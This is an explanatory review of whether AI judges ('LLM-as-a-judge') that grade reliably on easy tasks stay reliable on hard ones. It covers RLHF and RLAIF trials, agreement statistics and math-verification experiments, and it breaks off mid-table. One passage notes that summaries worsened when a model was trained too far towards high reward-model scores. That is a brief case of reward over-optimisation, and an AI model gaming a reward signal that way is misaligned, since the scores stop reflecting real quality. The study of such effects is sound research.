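# Whether AI feedback that is reliable on easy tasks is reliable on hard ones

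## What AI feedback is, and what makes a task hard to judge

AI feedback is a label, score, comparison or written criticism that an AI system gives on a piece of work. The work is usually text that another AI system wrote, such as a summary, a solution to a math problem or a reply to a medical question. The feedback usually comes from a large language model, a program that learns from a lot of text and can follow written instructions. Researchers call a model used this way a judge, and they call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge".

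Developers adopted AI judges because the older methods each had a serious drawback. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compares expert assessors with automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE. The experts weigh a text as a whole and in context, but they are expensive and scarce. The automatic measures are fast, but they count the words that a text shares with a reference answer, so they do badly on stories or instructions, where good answers need not share many words. An AI judge is nearly as fast and can follow an argument. Much of the early evidence that judges work came from tasks such as summarising a short post, but developers now use them on proofs, medical advice, legal reasoning and research.

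### How a judge works and where its output goes

A judge receives a prompt that contains the task, the work to be judged and an instruction. In the sample prompts that Gu and colleagues collect, the work is a summary of a news article. One prompt asks for a score from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Another asks which of two summaries is better, and variants of it allow a tie or distinguish "both good" from "both bad". A third asks for a yes or no on whether the article supports a given sentence. A judge that accepts or rejects whole answers also chooses between two verdicts. A judge can also write a criticism, with or without a verdict.

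Small choices in this set-up change the result. For example, judges often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to run the comparison twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the two verdicts conflict.

The judge's output has three main uses. Developers turn verdicts into benchmark scores, such as the share of a model's answers that the judge accepts on a fixed set of tasks. Researchers use judges to label datasets that people used to label by hand, for instance by marking search results as relevant or irrelevant. Developers also use the verdicts to train other models.

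The best-known training method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. A model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer people picked.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model towards answers that score well.

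In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge makes the choice in step 2 instead of a person, and the other steps can stay the same. Early trials of this substitution used summarisation and dialogue tasks.

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the judge's verdicts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the judge marked each criterion true or false. The reward was the total weight of the criteria marked true, divided by the total of the positive weights. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an answer meets only the first and third, its reward is 0.7. If the judge wrongly marked the first criterion false, the reward would fall to 0.2, and the training algorithm cannot detect such an error.

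### Measuring a judge

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts they take as correct from an answer key, a person or a panel. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Agreement can mislead badly when most answers are good. The table shows two invented judges on the same 1,000 answers.

| Reference label | Lenient judge accepts | Lenient judge rejects | Careful judge accepts | Careful judge rejects |
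|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (950) | 931 | 19 | 855 | 95 |
| Wrong (50) | 48 | 2 | 5 | 45 |

The lenient judge agrees with the reference on 93.3% of the answers and the careful judge on 90%, but the lenient judge accepts 48 of the 50 wrong answers. Its true positive rate, the share of correct answers it accepts, is 98%, and its true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, is 4%. Both rates are 90% for the careful judge.

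Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if two raters each accepted answers at their usual rate but chose which ones at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. The lenient judge accepts 97.9% of all answers and the reference labels mark 95% as correct, so p_e is 0.95 × 0.979 + 0.05 × 0.021, or about 0.931. Skill could raise agreement above that level by at most about 0.069, and the judge's kappa is 0.03.

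Kappa also depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers in the test set. The careful judge gets a kappa of only 0.43 on these answers, but with the same two rates it would get 0.80 on a set that was half correct and half wrong. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Balanced Accuracy* that kappa can fall towards zero on a lopsided set even for a judge that does well on the rare class. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its lopsided test sets for this reason, citing a paradox of high agreement and low kappa that Cicchetti and Feinstein documented in 1990. A low kappa on such a set may therefore come from a useless judge or a decent one, and the two separate rates are needed to tell them apart.

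Collot and colleagues prefer to add the two rates and subtract 1, which gives Youden's J, because J determines how much a judge shrinks the gap between two models. If one model is correct 10 percentage points more often than another, the measured gap will be J times 10 points, provided the judge's two rates are the same for both models. The careful judge, with a J of 0.80, would measure a gap of 8 points. The lenient judge would measure 0.2 points, which is too small to notice. In one real case from their work, 8.3% of the responses broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and another caught 57%, but the second had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) because it raised fewer false alarms.

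Comparisons between two answers suffer less from this, since a researcher can put the better answer first half the time and so fix the chance level at 50%, but ties complicate the calculation. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers with human verdicts, and found agreement of 0.79 to 0.85 but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because a verdict can be a win for either answer or a tie. That chance level is too low to explain the gap, since agreement of 0.85 would then give a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them, which may explain much of the difference. The gap was smaller in one study covered by the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*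 (2026), which had raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

### Four meanings of "hard"

*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares sorting tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, since the second category groups together many different kinds. The word "hard" has the same problem in discussions of AI feedback, where it can mean at least four different things.

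Some tasks are hard to solve but easy to check. Sudoku is the standard example, and Jason Wei uses it in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Filling the grid means trying many candidates against the constraints, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. By contrast, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Preparation can also make a task easier to check. An answer key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition mathematics problem, whereas a judge without one has to follow the reasoning or solve the problem independently. Checkable tasks are those whose answers can be compared with a known correct result, and they supply most of the clean evidence about judges.

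Work can be hard to judge even when it takes no effort to produce. Wei's example is a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose and years to test. Judging is also harder when bad work is made to look good. *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' judgments with human verdicts on 20 datasets. One dataset asks which of two answers follows an instruction better, and it includes adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. The kappa between GPT-4o and the human labels was 0.84 on the ordinary pairs and 0.58 on the adversarial ones. For a smaller model, Mixtral 8x7B, it fell from 0.54 to 0.06. These are 2024 models, and the levels will have changed since, but the adversarial pairs were harder to compare even though their instructions need not be much harder to follow.

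Experts may also disagree about what good work is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three certified psychiatrists use the same rubric to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages from people in distress. Their intraclass correlation, which measures how much ratings reflect the replies rather than the raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the rated qualities, below the common minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention-deficit disorder. Interviews traced the disagreement to their clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another put keeping the patient engaged first, and a third stressed cultural background. Three raters are too few to show how common such disagreements are among psychiatrists, but their ratings show that training and a shared rubric do not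 guarantee a usable reference label, even for short replies.

Finally, the judge may lack context. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, give the example "Is coffee good for you?" A reply that praises antioxidants and alertness may suit most readers but be wrong for someone with high blood pressure. A skilled judge can't make up for not knowing who asked, though a doctor who knew the patient might judge the reply easily. The problem is common in popular benchmarks, where three language models all classified 1,881 of 3,580 queries as needing more context. When the researchers supplied invented details about the user, agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among AI judges and by about 3 to 5 among people, and the winner changed in some comparisons between models.

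The meanings overlap in practice. The psychiatrists saw isolated text, without the posture, history and body language that clinicians normally use, so some of their disagreement may have come from missing context. Mental-health advice is a clear example of a judgement task, where an assessor, often an expert, must weigh considerations or context to decide how good the work is. *benchmarking real work*, another LessWrong post, similarly distinguishes tasks with an unclear goal from tasks where the goal is clear but success is hard to check.

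The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An answer key or a more capable judge helps tell good work from bad, and asking the user a few questions can supply context. None of these remedies resolves a disagreement between experts who know the facts and want different things. A judge that matched the psychiatrists' average score might be matching a score that none of them would defend. Likewise, an experiment showing that judges cope with harder mathematics problems is weak evidence that they can reliably judge psychiatric advice.

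### Three forms of the question

Saying that AI feedback reliable on easy tasks is also reliable on hard ones can mean that its accuracy stays about the same, which is called transfer of level. For example, a judge shows transfer of level if it is right on 90% of summaries and 88% of proofs. Someone who wants to use the judge on proofs without further checks needs this kind of transfer.

Reliability on easy tasks can also carry over to hard ones in the sense that the best judges stay the best, which is transfer of ranking. Suppose three judges score 90, 85 and 80% on summaries and 65, 60 and 55% on proofs. Each scores 25 points lower on proofs, but their order is the same, so the easy test can still be used to choose which judge to use or improve. Judges may also all stay near 85% on both tasks while their order changes.

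A developer who trains a model on the feedback may care about neither figure, only about whether the trained model improves, and more accurate feedback may not produce a better model. Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. When the judge was the open model GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate in all four settings they measured, but the models trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. They attribute this to the training algorithm, which generates eight answers to a question and learns from the differences in their rewards. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. Ratings produce fewer ties, so the model can learn more from them even when they are somewhat less accurate.

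The gains were small, between 0.005 and 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trained models were tiny by current standards. Three stronger AI models supplied the reference labels by majority vote, and one of the three also graded the trained models. The experiment is therefore better evidence that accuracy and usefulness can diverge than of how often they do.

The most direct way to learn whether a judge is reliable on a hard task is to test it on that task. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human verdicts on each task before using it there. But reference labels are scarcest on hard tasks, where people most need help with judging. Experts are few and expensive, they may disagree, and the true answer may take years to learn, as with the effects of a new diet. Labels from people without special training are cheaper, but they may make a judge look more reliable than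 expert labels would. On the graded datasets that Bavaresco and colleagues examined, every model tracked the ratings of non-experts more closely than those of experts.

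## Training trials on summarisation and dialogue

The first large trials of AI feedback used tasks for which people could supply thousands of labels. The most studied task was summarising Reddit posts, using data from an earlier experiment with human feedback, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). In that experiment, hired labellers saw a post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary. The posts were at most 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's summaries were under 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The researchers had filtered out posts on topics such as suicide, a subject on which the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most.

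Stiennon and colleagues point out that anyone can find the mistakes in such a summary by reading the original, and that these mistakes usually do little harm. Choosing between two imperfect summaries can still be difficult. In one post, a bride-to-be worried that she would cry while trying on dresses with her future mother-in-law, and that her bridesmaids would never get anything done. One summary covered both worries but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second.

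### How the labels train a model

The reward model gives each summary a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The summarising model then practises against the reward model, and its reward for a summary is

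R = r − β log(π_new / π_start)

Here π_new is the probability the model now gives the summary, π_start is the probability it gave before this training began, and β sets how much the difference matters. The second term lowers the reward for text that the original model would rarely have written. This keeps the model's summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on, because summaries eventually got worse when the researchers trained the model too far towards high scores.

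The method worked well on this task. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to those written by Reddit users. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate example summaries (supervised fine-tuning).

### Replacing human labels with AI labels

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (2022). To make an assistant both helpful and harmless, they trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences, and also had the assistant revise its own replies. The assistant did better than one trained only with supervised fine-tuning. They did not compare the two kinds of label directly, so their result left open whether AI labels could replace human ones.

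Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made that comparison with Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now several generations old. The judge was the large version and the model in training was the extra-small one. For each pair of summaries, they obtained a label as follows:

1. The prompt described a good summary in terms of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. It then gave the post and both summaries and asked the judge to explain which was better.
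2. The researchers added the judge's explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=".
3. They read off the probabilities that the judge gave to "1" and "2" as the next token.
4. They repeated the process with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the two results.

If summary A got a probability of 0.8 when shown first and 0.6 when shown second, its label would be the average, 0.7. The reward model learned from these fractions, so its scores differed less for close calls than for clear ones. Swapping the order was necessary because the large judge chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, compared with 56% for the extra-small version.

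The two dialogue tasks used conversations from Anthropic, each with two possible replies. The better reply was the more helpful and honest one in the first task and the less harmful one in the second. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the judge's labels and another on the original human labels, then trained the small model against each. The baseline was the small model before this last step.

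AI feedback also had some influence on the RLHF models, because Lee and colleagues used it to help pick the final version of every trained model. They had a language model judge how often each candidate's answers beat the baseline's, and then read a dozen examples themselves.

Human raters did the final evaluation, ranking the different models' answers without ties. Three raters assessed each of about 2,000 sets of answers. For harmlessness, they marked each reply separately as harmless or harmful, because many replies were equally safe.

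| Task and measure | As measured | After correction for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
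| Harmless dialogue: harmless replies, baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless replies, RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless replies, RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

RLAIF and RLHF did about equally well on summaries and helpful dialogue, with no statistically significant difference between them. With this number of ratings, a true difference of a few points could easily have gone undetected. RLAIF did clearly better on harmless dialogue, but that measure covers only safety, and a model that refused every request would also score well on it.

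The correction for length matters most for summaries. The RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters, the RLHF summaries 161 and the baseline's 132, and raters may have preferred longer ones. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the result for summaries of equal length. RLAIF's win rate against the baseline fell from 71% to 59%. They call the method imperfect, and it may also remove some real differences in quality, since a longer summary can cover more of the post.

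Like AI judges, reward models trained on human labels can be biased towards longer text. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but one such model, trained by Stiennon and colleagues, scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

### What the 78% agreement rests on

Lee and colleagues also measured how often the judge's choice matched the human label. With the best prompt for each task, agreement was 78.0% on summaries, 69.1% on helpful dialogue and 72.1% on harmless dialogue. They concluded that 78% was good because people had agreed with each other 73–77% of the time on the same dataset. If that comparison were fair, the judge would be about as reliable as a person at judging summaries.

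But the 73–77% does not describe the dataset as a whole. It combines two figures from Stiennon and colleagues, who found 77% agreement between labellers and researchers and 73% between one researcher and another. Both figures cover only pairs in which the same small supervised model had written the two summaries. They chose these pairs because they had the most researcher labels for them, and they left out cases where either person was indifferent. Human agreement was quite different on other pairs:

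| Pairs of summaries | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the small supervised model | Labeller and researcher | 77% |
| Both from the small supervised model | Two researchers | 73% |
| Both from a larger model trained on human feedback | Two labellers | 60% |
| One from a supervised model, one by the Reddit user | Two researchers | about 80% |
| All pairs used for training | Two labellers | 72% |

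The 60% agreement figure has a wide margin of error, about 6 points either way, but low agreement is unsurprising there because two summaries from a good model differ less in quality. Judging therefore becomes harder as the work improves, even on an easy task.

Lee and colleagues tested the judge on an easier set of pairs. Labellers had rated each pair on a nine-point scale, from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs rated 1, 2, 8 or 9, which excluded those the labeller was unsure about. The judge's 78% agreement was therefore measured on confident pairs, while the 73–77% human agreement was measured on pairs not filtered for confidence.

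No one appears to have measured human agreement on exactly those confident pairs, but a similar filter used by Stiennon and colleagues suggests what it might be. They set a confidence threshold for each labeller, above which they expected the labeller to agree with researchers 80% of the time. If that figure applies here, the judge was slightly less reliable than a person, although the published comparison makes it look slightly more reliable. The difference is small, and the judge was clearly useful on these pairs. Its accuracy on the uncertain pairs, which make up the harder part of the task, remains unknown.

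A judge can agree with human labellers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that 83% of people prefer the better summary in every pair. Two people chosen at random would agree 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of the time, which is the rate for labellers on the training pairs. A judge that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with a random person 83% of the time. If people were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, with the same 72% agreement overall, that judge would score only 72%. The best possible score against a single labeller on such data is therefore between 72% and 83%, so a judge can match human agreement and still make many avoidable mistakes. Similarly, the majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for one labeller.

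*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), which used the same preference data as *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, suggests what a confidence filter removes. All 22 votes on one pair went to the same summary, while the votes on another split 11 to 11, so no judge could expect to match a randomly chosen labeller on the second pair more than half the time. Gooding and Mansoor argue that high agreement largely reflects an obvious gap in quality. Such a gap should also raise a labeller's confidence, although confidence and agreement are different things.

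They then trained reward models on 2,000 pairs each, selected by level of agreement, and compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The scores of the model trained on the highest-agreement pairs correlated well with the experts' ratings of factual consistency (rank correlation 0.75) but poorly with their ratings of coherence (0.35). A model trained on a mixture of clear and close pairs did worse on consistency (0.35) but better on coherence (0.54), and was the most accurate on a random test set. These results come from single small training runs, but they suggest that clear and close pairs carry information about different qualities. A test that used only clear pairs might therefore miss some of a judge's weaknesses.

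The filter also makes it hard to compare tasks, because Lee and colleagues applied it only to summaries. The judge's higher score on summaries (78%, against 69% and 72% on the two dialogue tasks) therefore doesn't show that summaries are easier to judge. The researchers thought summaries were more complex to rate, and suggested that this was why detailed instructions helped there but had mixed effects on dialogue. If they were right, the judge scored highest on the hardest of the three tasks, but that may be only because of the filter.

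The dialogue labels may also have been less consistent than the summary labels. Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human labels 79.3% of the time for summaries, 76.0% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. A low score for the judge on harmlessness may therefore be due as much to inconsistent labels as to the judge's errors.

Agreement covers only the judge's choice, not its reasons. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge rejected a summary partly because it claimed the summary said the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college. The summary mentioned her "lack of college graduation". This mistake would mislead anyone who relied on the written criticism, and a developer who used only the verdict would not notice it.

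### Whether a better judge trained a better model

If RLAIF works only when the judge is accurate, its success on summaries is indirect evidence that the judge is accurate. Lee and colleagues tested this connection by training two summarising models on labels from the large judge, which was given the detailed prompt for one model and a basic prompt for the other. Raters preferred the model trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length. The judge's agreement with people differed by only 1.9 points between the prompts, so the researchers suggested that small improvements in a judge may noticeably improve the model trained on its labels. They cautioned that two models were too few for a firm conclusion.

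Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They replaced the large judge with the extra-small one, which agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, and kept everything else the same.

| Judge and prompt | Judge's agreement with people | Reward model's accuracy | Preferred to baseline | After correction for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, detailed prompt (main trial) | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
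| Extra-small, detailed prompt | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| Large, detailed prompt (prompt trial) | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% | 63% |
| Large, basic prompt (prompt trial) | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |

After correction for length, a judge that was 15 points worse produced the same win rate over the baseline. The detailed prompt also gave 71% in one trial and 67% in the other, so these figures can vary between evaluations. Of the reward models, the one from the basic prompt predicted human labels better, yet it led to worse summaries.

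One possible explanation is that random mistakes partly cancel out because a reward model learns from tens of thousands of labels. Another is that the baseline was weak enough for rough guidance to improve it. In either case, a successful training trial on summaries is poor evidence that the judge was accurate. Results on the harmless dialogue task support the same conclusion. The reward model trained on AI labels predicted human labels slightly less accurately than the reward model it was compared with (69.7% against 72.1%), but the dialogue model trained with it produced half as many harmful replies.

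### How much of the gain came from the feedback

A stronger baseline can make most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback disappear. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined the usual recipe for open models of the time, in which developers first trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then improved it with feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The feedback step raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most of the models. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers matched or beat those trained with the full recipe, and adding GPT-4's feedback then brought little or no improvement. The researchers found the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4, and they attributed virtually all of the gain from the feedback step to the use of a weaker model to write the example answers.

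A simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked by quality, illustrates why imitating the teacher model may work better than feedback. The student model usually gives answers around the 40th percentile and the teacher around the 80th. Feedback moves the student towards the best of its own answers, but these are rarely as good as the teacher's. Even a perfectly accurate judge would not help much, since it can only choose among the answers it receives.

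No people took part in this evaluation. The model that gave the feedback also judged the final answers, so the win rates show how often GPT-4 or Claude chose each trained model's answers, but not which answers people would have preferred. Using the same model for both should have favoured the models trained on feedback, which makes the result more striking. Sharma and colleagues also limit their claim, and expect AI feedback to be promising where the labels are accurate and the model's own answers include some good ones.

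The weak-teacher explanation fits part of the summarisation result. The baseline was trained on summaries written by Reddit users, and raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to the users' summaries 79% of the time. The judge was also much larger than the model being trained, and its labels transferred some of its knowledge to that model.

Learning from a stronger model cannot explain the whole result, because Lee and colleagues also ran a trial on helpful dialogue in which the judge and the starting model were the same model. The judge scored each reply directly from 1 to 10, without a reward model. The score was the average of the ten numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. Raters preferred the trained model to the starting one 66% of the time. There was no stronger teacher, so the improvement must have come from the model's ability to recognise a better reply than the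 one it would usually write. That ability makes AI feedback attractive on hard tasks, but this trial demonstrates it only for everyday conversation.

The effect of AI feedback also depends on the model being trained. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, two open models of the same size, Mistral 7B and Llama 7B, reached win rates of 71.1% and 45.0% after training on GPT-4's feedback. When the researchers trained each model on the preference data built from the other's answers, the win rates changed only to 68.5% and 47.6%. The result of a training trial therefore depends on the student, the teacher and the baseline as well as the judge, so any of them could explain a good or bad result on a new task.

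### How far the trials reach

Human feedback already worked on all three tasks in the main comparison. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, and found that neither RLAIF nor RLHF meaningfully improved on the baseline after correction for length. This result narrows the claim that AI feedback is as good as human feedback, because the two can also be equal when neither helps. It does not show that the AI judge was at fault, since human labels failed as well.

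Some evidence on transfer to new material comes from models trained on human labels. Stiennon and colleagues tested their summarising models on news articles after training them to summarise only Reddit posts. The larger model did almost as well as one of the same size trained to imitate news summaries. They also tested their larger reward model, trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries, on pairs of news summaries. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. On comparable pairs of Reddit summaries, the reward model had agreed with labellers 69.7% of the time, and labellers had agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Agreement therefore fell by about 3 points for the reward model and about 4 for people, so most of the fall probably came from the news pairs being harder to tell apart. This is encouraging evidence that a reward model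 can stay about as accurate on new material, relative to people, but it covers only a move from one kind of summary to another. A reader can check either kind against its source in a minute or two, which is rarely possible with a legal opinion or a diagnosis.

Lee and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to medicine, law or employment. They urge extreme caution in those fields because an AI judge's biases could pass into the trained model and grow stronger. They regard preferences from trained human experts who follow strict rules as the standard there.

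## Controlled experiments that vary problem difficulty

The training trials could not isolate the effect of difficulty because their tasks also differed in labels, prompts and filters. Mathematics allows a cleaner test because researchers can give a judge the same instruction on easy and hard problems and check every verdict against an answer key.

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *From Calculation to Adjudication*. They showed each judge a problem with two worked answers and asked whether both were correct, only the first, only the second, or neither. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The easiest problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the hardest from MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the accuracy of five of the eight judges.

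| Judge | GSM8K, all pairs | MATH, all pairs | GSM8K, one answer correct | MATH, one answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.1% | 61.2% | 78.2% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.2% | 62.4% | 76.9% | 79.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.4% | 58.0% | 64.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.9% | 50.7% | 56.2% | 57.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.3% | 50.4% | 27.8% | 22.6% |

Every judge did worse on the harder problems in MATH than on the easy ones, and seven of the eight fell by 27 to 31 points. The judges ranked in nearly the same order on both sets of problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

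However, much of the fall in accuracy may come from the mix of answers. The best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both answers were correct, and they did worst when both were wrong. Models fail more often on MATH's competition problems, which therefore produce more pairs with two wrong answers. On pairs with exactly one correct answer, five of the eight judges did better on MATH than on GSM8K. Researchers need to measure accuracy on correct and wrong answers separately to isolate the effect of difficulty.

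### Separating difficulty from the mix of answers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, did this on a much larger scale. They collected 2,347 mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level, and 1,196 multiple-choice questions testing college-level knowledge in 14 subjects. Another 901 problems tested language reasoning and included logic puzzles, questions about short passages and graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o and 14 open models solved the problems and also judged the solutions.

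The experiment had four steps:

1. Each model attempted each problem 64 times.
2. The researchers checked the final answers against the key and calculated each model's pass rate, the share of its attempts that were correct.
3. They averaged the 15 pass rates to get the problem's difficulty score.
4. Each judge assessed eight attempts by each model, four correct and four wrong where possible. It saw no reference answer, and it explained its reasoning before giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

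In symbols, the difficulty score of a problem x is

d(x) = (p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + p₁₅(x)) / 15

where p₁(x) is the first model's pass rate on the problem, and so on. If five models always solve a problem, five solve it half the time and five never do, its score is 0.5. A high score means an easy problem. The score measures how hard a problem was for these models to solve, which may differ from how hard a solution is to check.

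The researchers then sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. As problems became easier, the true positive rate rose steadily in all three subject areas and across model families. The true negative rate showed no clear trend. A judge that does well on easy problems is therefore likely to reject more correct answers on hard ones, while its ability to catch wrong answers may improve or worsen.

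Several checks support this result. In mathematics, the rise in the true positive rate also appeared with two other judging prompts and with a larger judge, Qwen3-235B. The main pattern held in all three areas when Zhou and colleagues estimated difficulty without an answer key, by measuring how much eight answers from one small model disagreed with each other.

### Judges check by solving

Zhou and colleagues' proposed explanation is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob's bag briefly holds six balls, two of them the same colour, and returning either of those two works, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. GPT-4o,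 acting as judge, identified the two matching balls but counted only one of them as a valid choice. It calculated the probability as 1/5 and rejected a correct solution.

A simple calculation shows why this habit would affect correct answers most. Suppose a judge solves a problem with probability s and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Let c be the chance that the judge and the author give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Then

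true positive rate = s

true negative rate = 1 − (1 − s)c

Suppose a judge grades answers by solving the problem itself and accepting only answers that match its own. Suppose also that when the judge gets the problem wrong, its answer has a 10% chance of matching the wrong answer it is grading. If harder problems reduce the judge's chance of solving them from 90% to 30%, the share of correct answers it accepts also falls from 90% to 30%, but the share of wrong answers it rejects falls only from 99% to 93%. A judge that cannot solve the problem still rejects most wrong answers, because its own wrong answer is usually a different one.

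A judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own can do worse than chance when there are few possible answers. A question with three options has two wrong ones, so a judge and an author who are both wrong will agree about half the time. A judge that always got such questions wrong would reject every correct answer, for a true positive rate of 0, and about half of the wrong answers, for a true negative rate of 0.5. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, would be 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why judges scored below 0.5 on hard language-reasoning problems, some of which had only three possible answers.

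To find out how common the problem was, they sampled 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty and had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations of its verdicts. In the hard set, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution, a larger share than on easier problems. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because GPT-4.1-mini's labels are themselves AI feedback on hard problems, and a mistake in GPT-4o's solution need not have caused the verdict. GPT-4.1-mini also found no such mistake in more than 60% of the hard set's false rejections.

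Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. Zhou and colleagues count an answer as correct if its final result matches the key, even if the reasoning is poor. On hard multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses make up a larger share of the correct answers, and a judge that rejects one for its bad reasoning is scored as wrong. The same trend appeared in mathematics, where lucky guesses are rarer, so they are unlikely to explain the whole trend.

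The answer key can also be debatable. In one puzzle, the premise was that platypuses are mammals, and the question was whether it follows that they are reptiles. The official answer is "Uncertain", presumably because no premise rules out an animal being both. Qwen2.5-72B rejected that answer in favor of "No", and many people would agree.

### Giving the judge a correct answer

If judges check by comparing answers, changing the answer they compare against should change their verdicts. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this with 160 questions that finance professionals wrote from scratch and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. One of the finance questions is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each answer with the correct solution in front of them.

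Five of the models then judged pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and had to pick the correct one. As a reference, they had either their own answer to the question, one written by a person, or none. The table shows their agreement (kappa) with the human graders, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: own answer | Answered wrongly: human reference |
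|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
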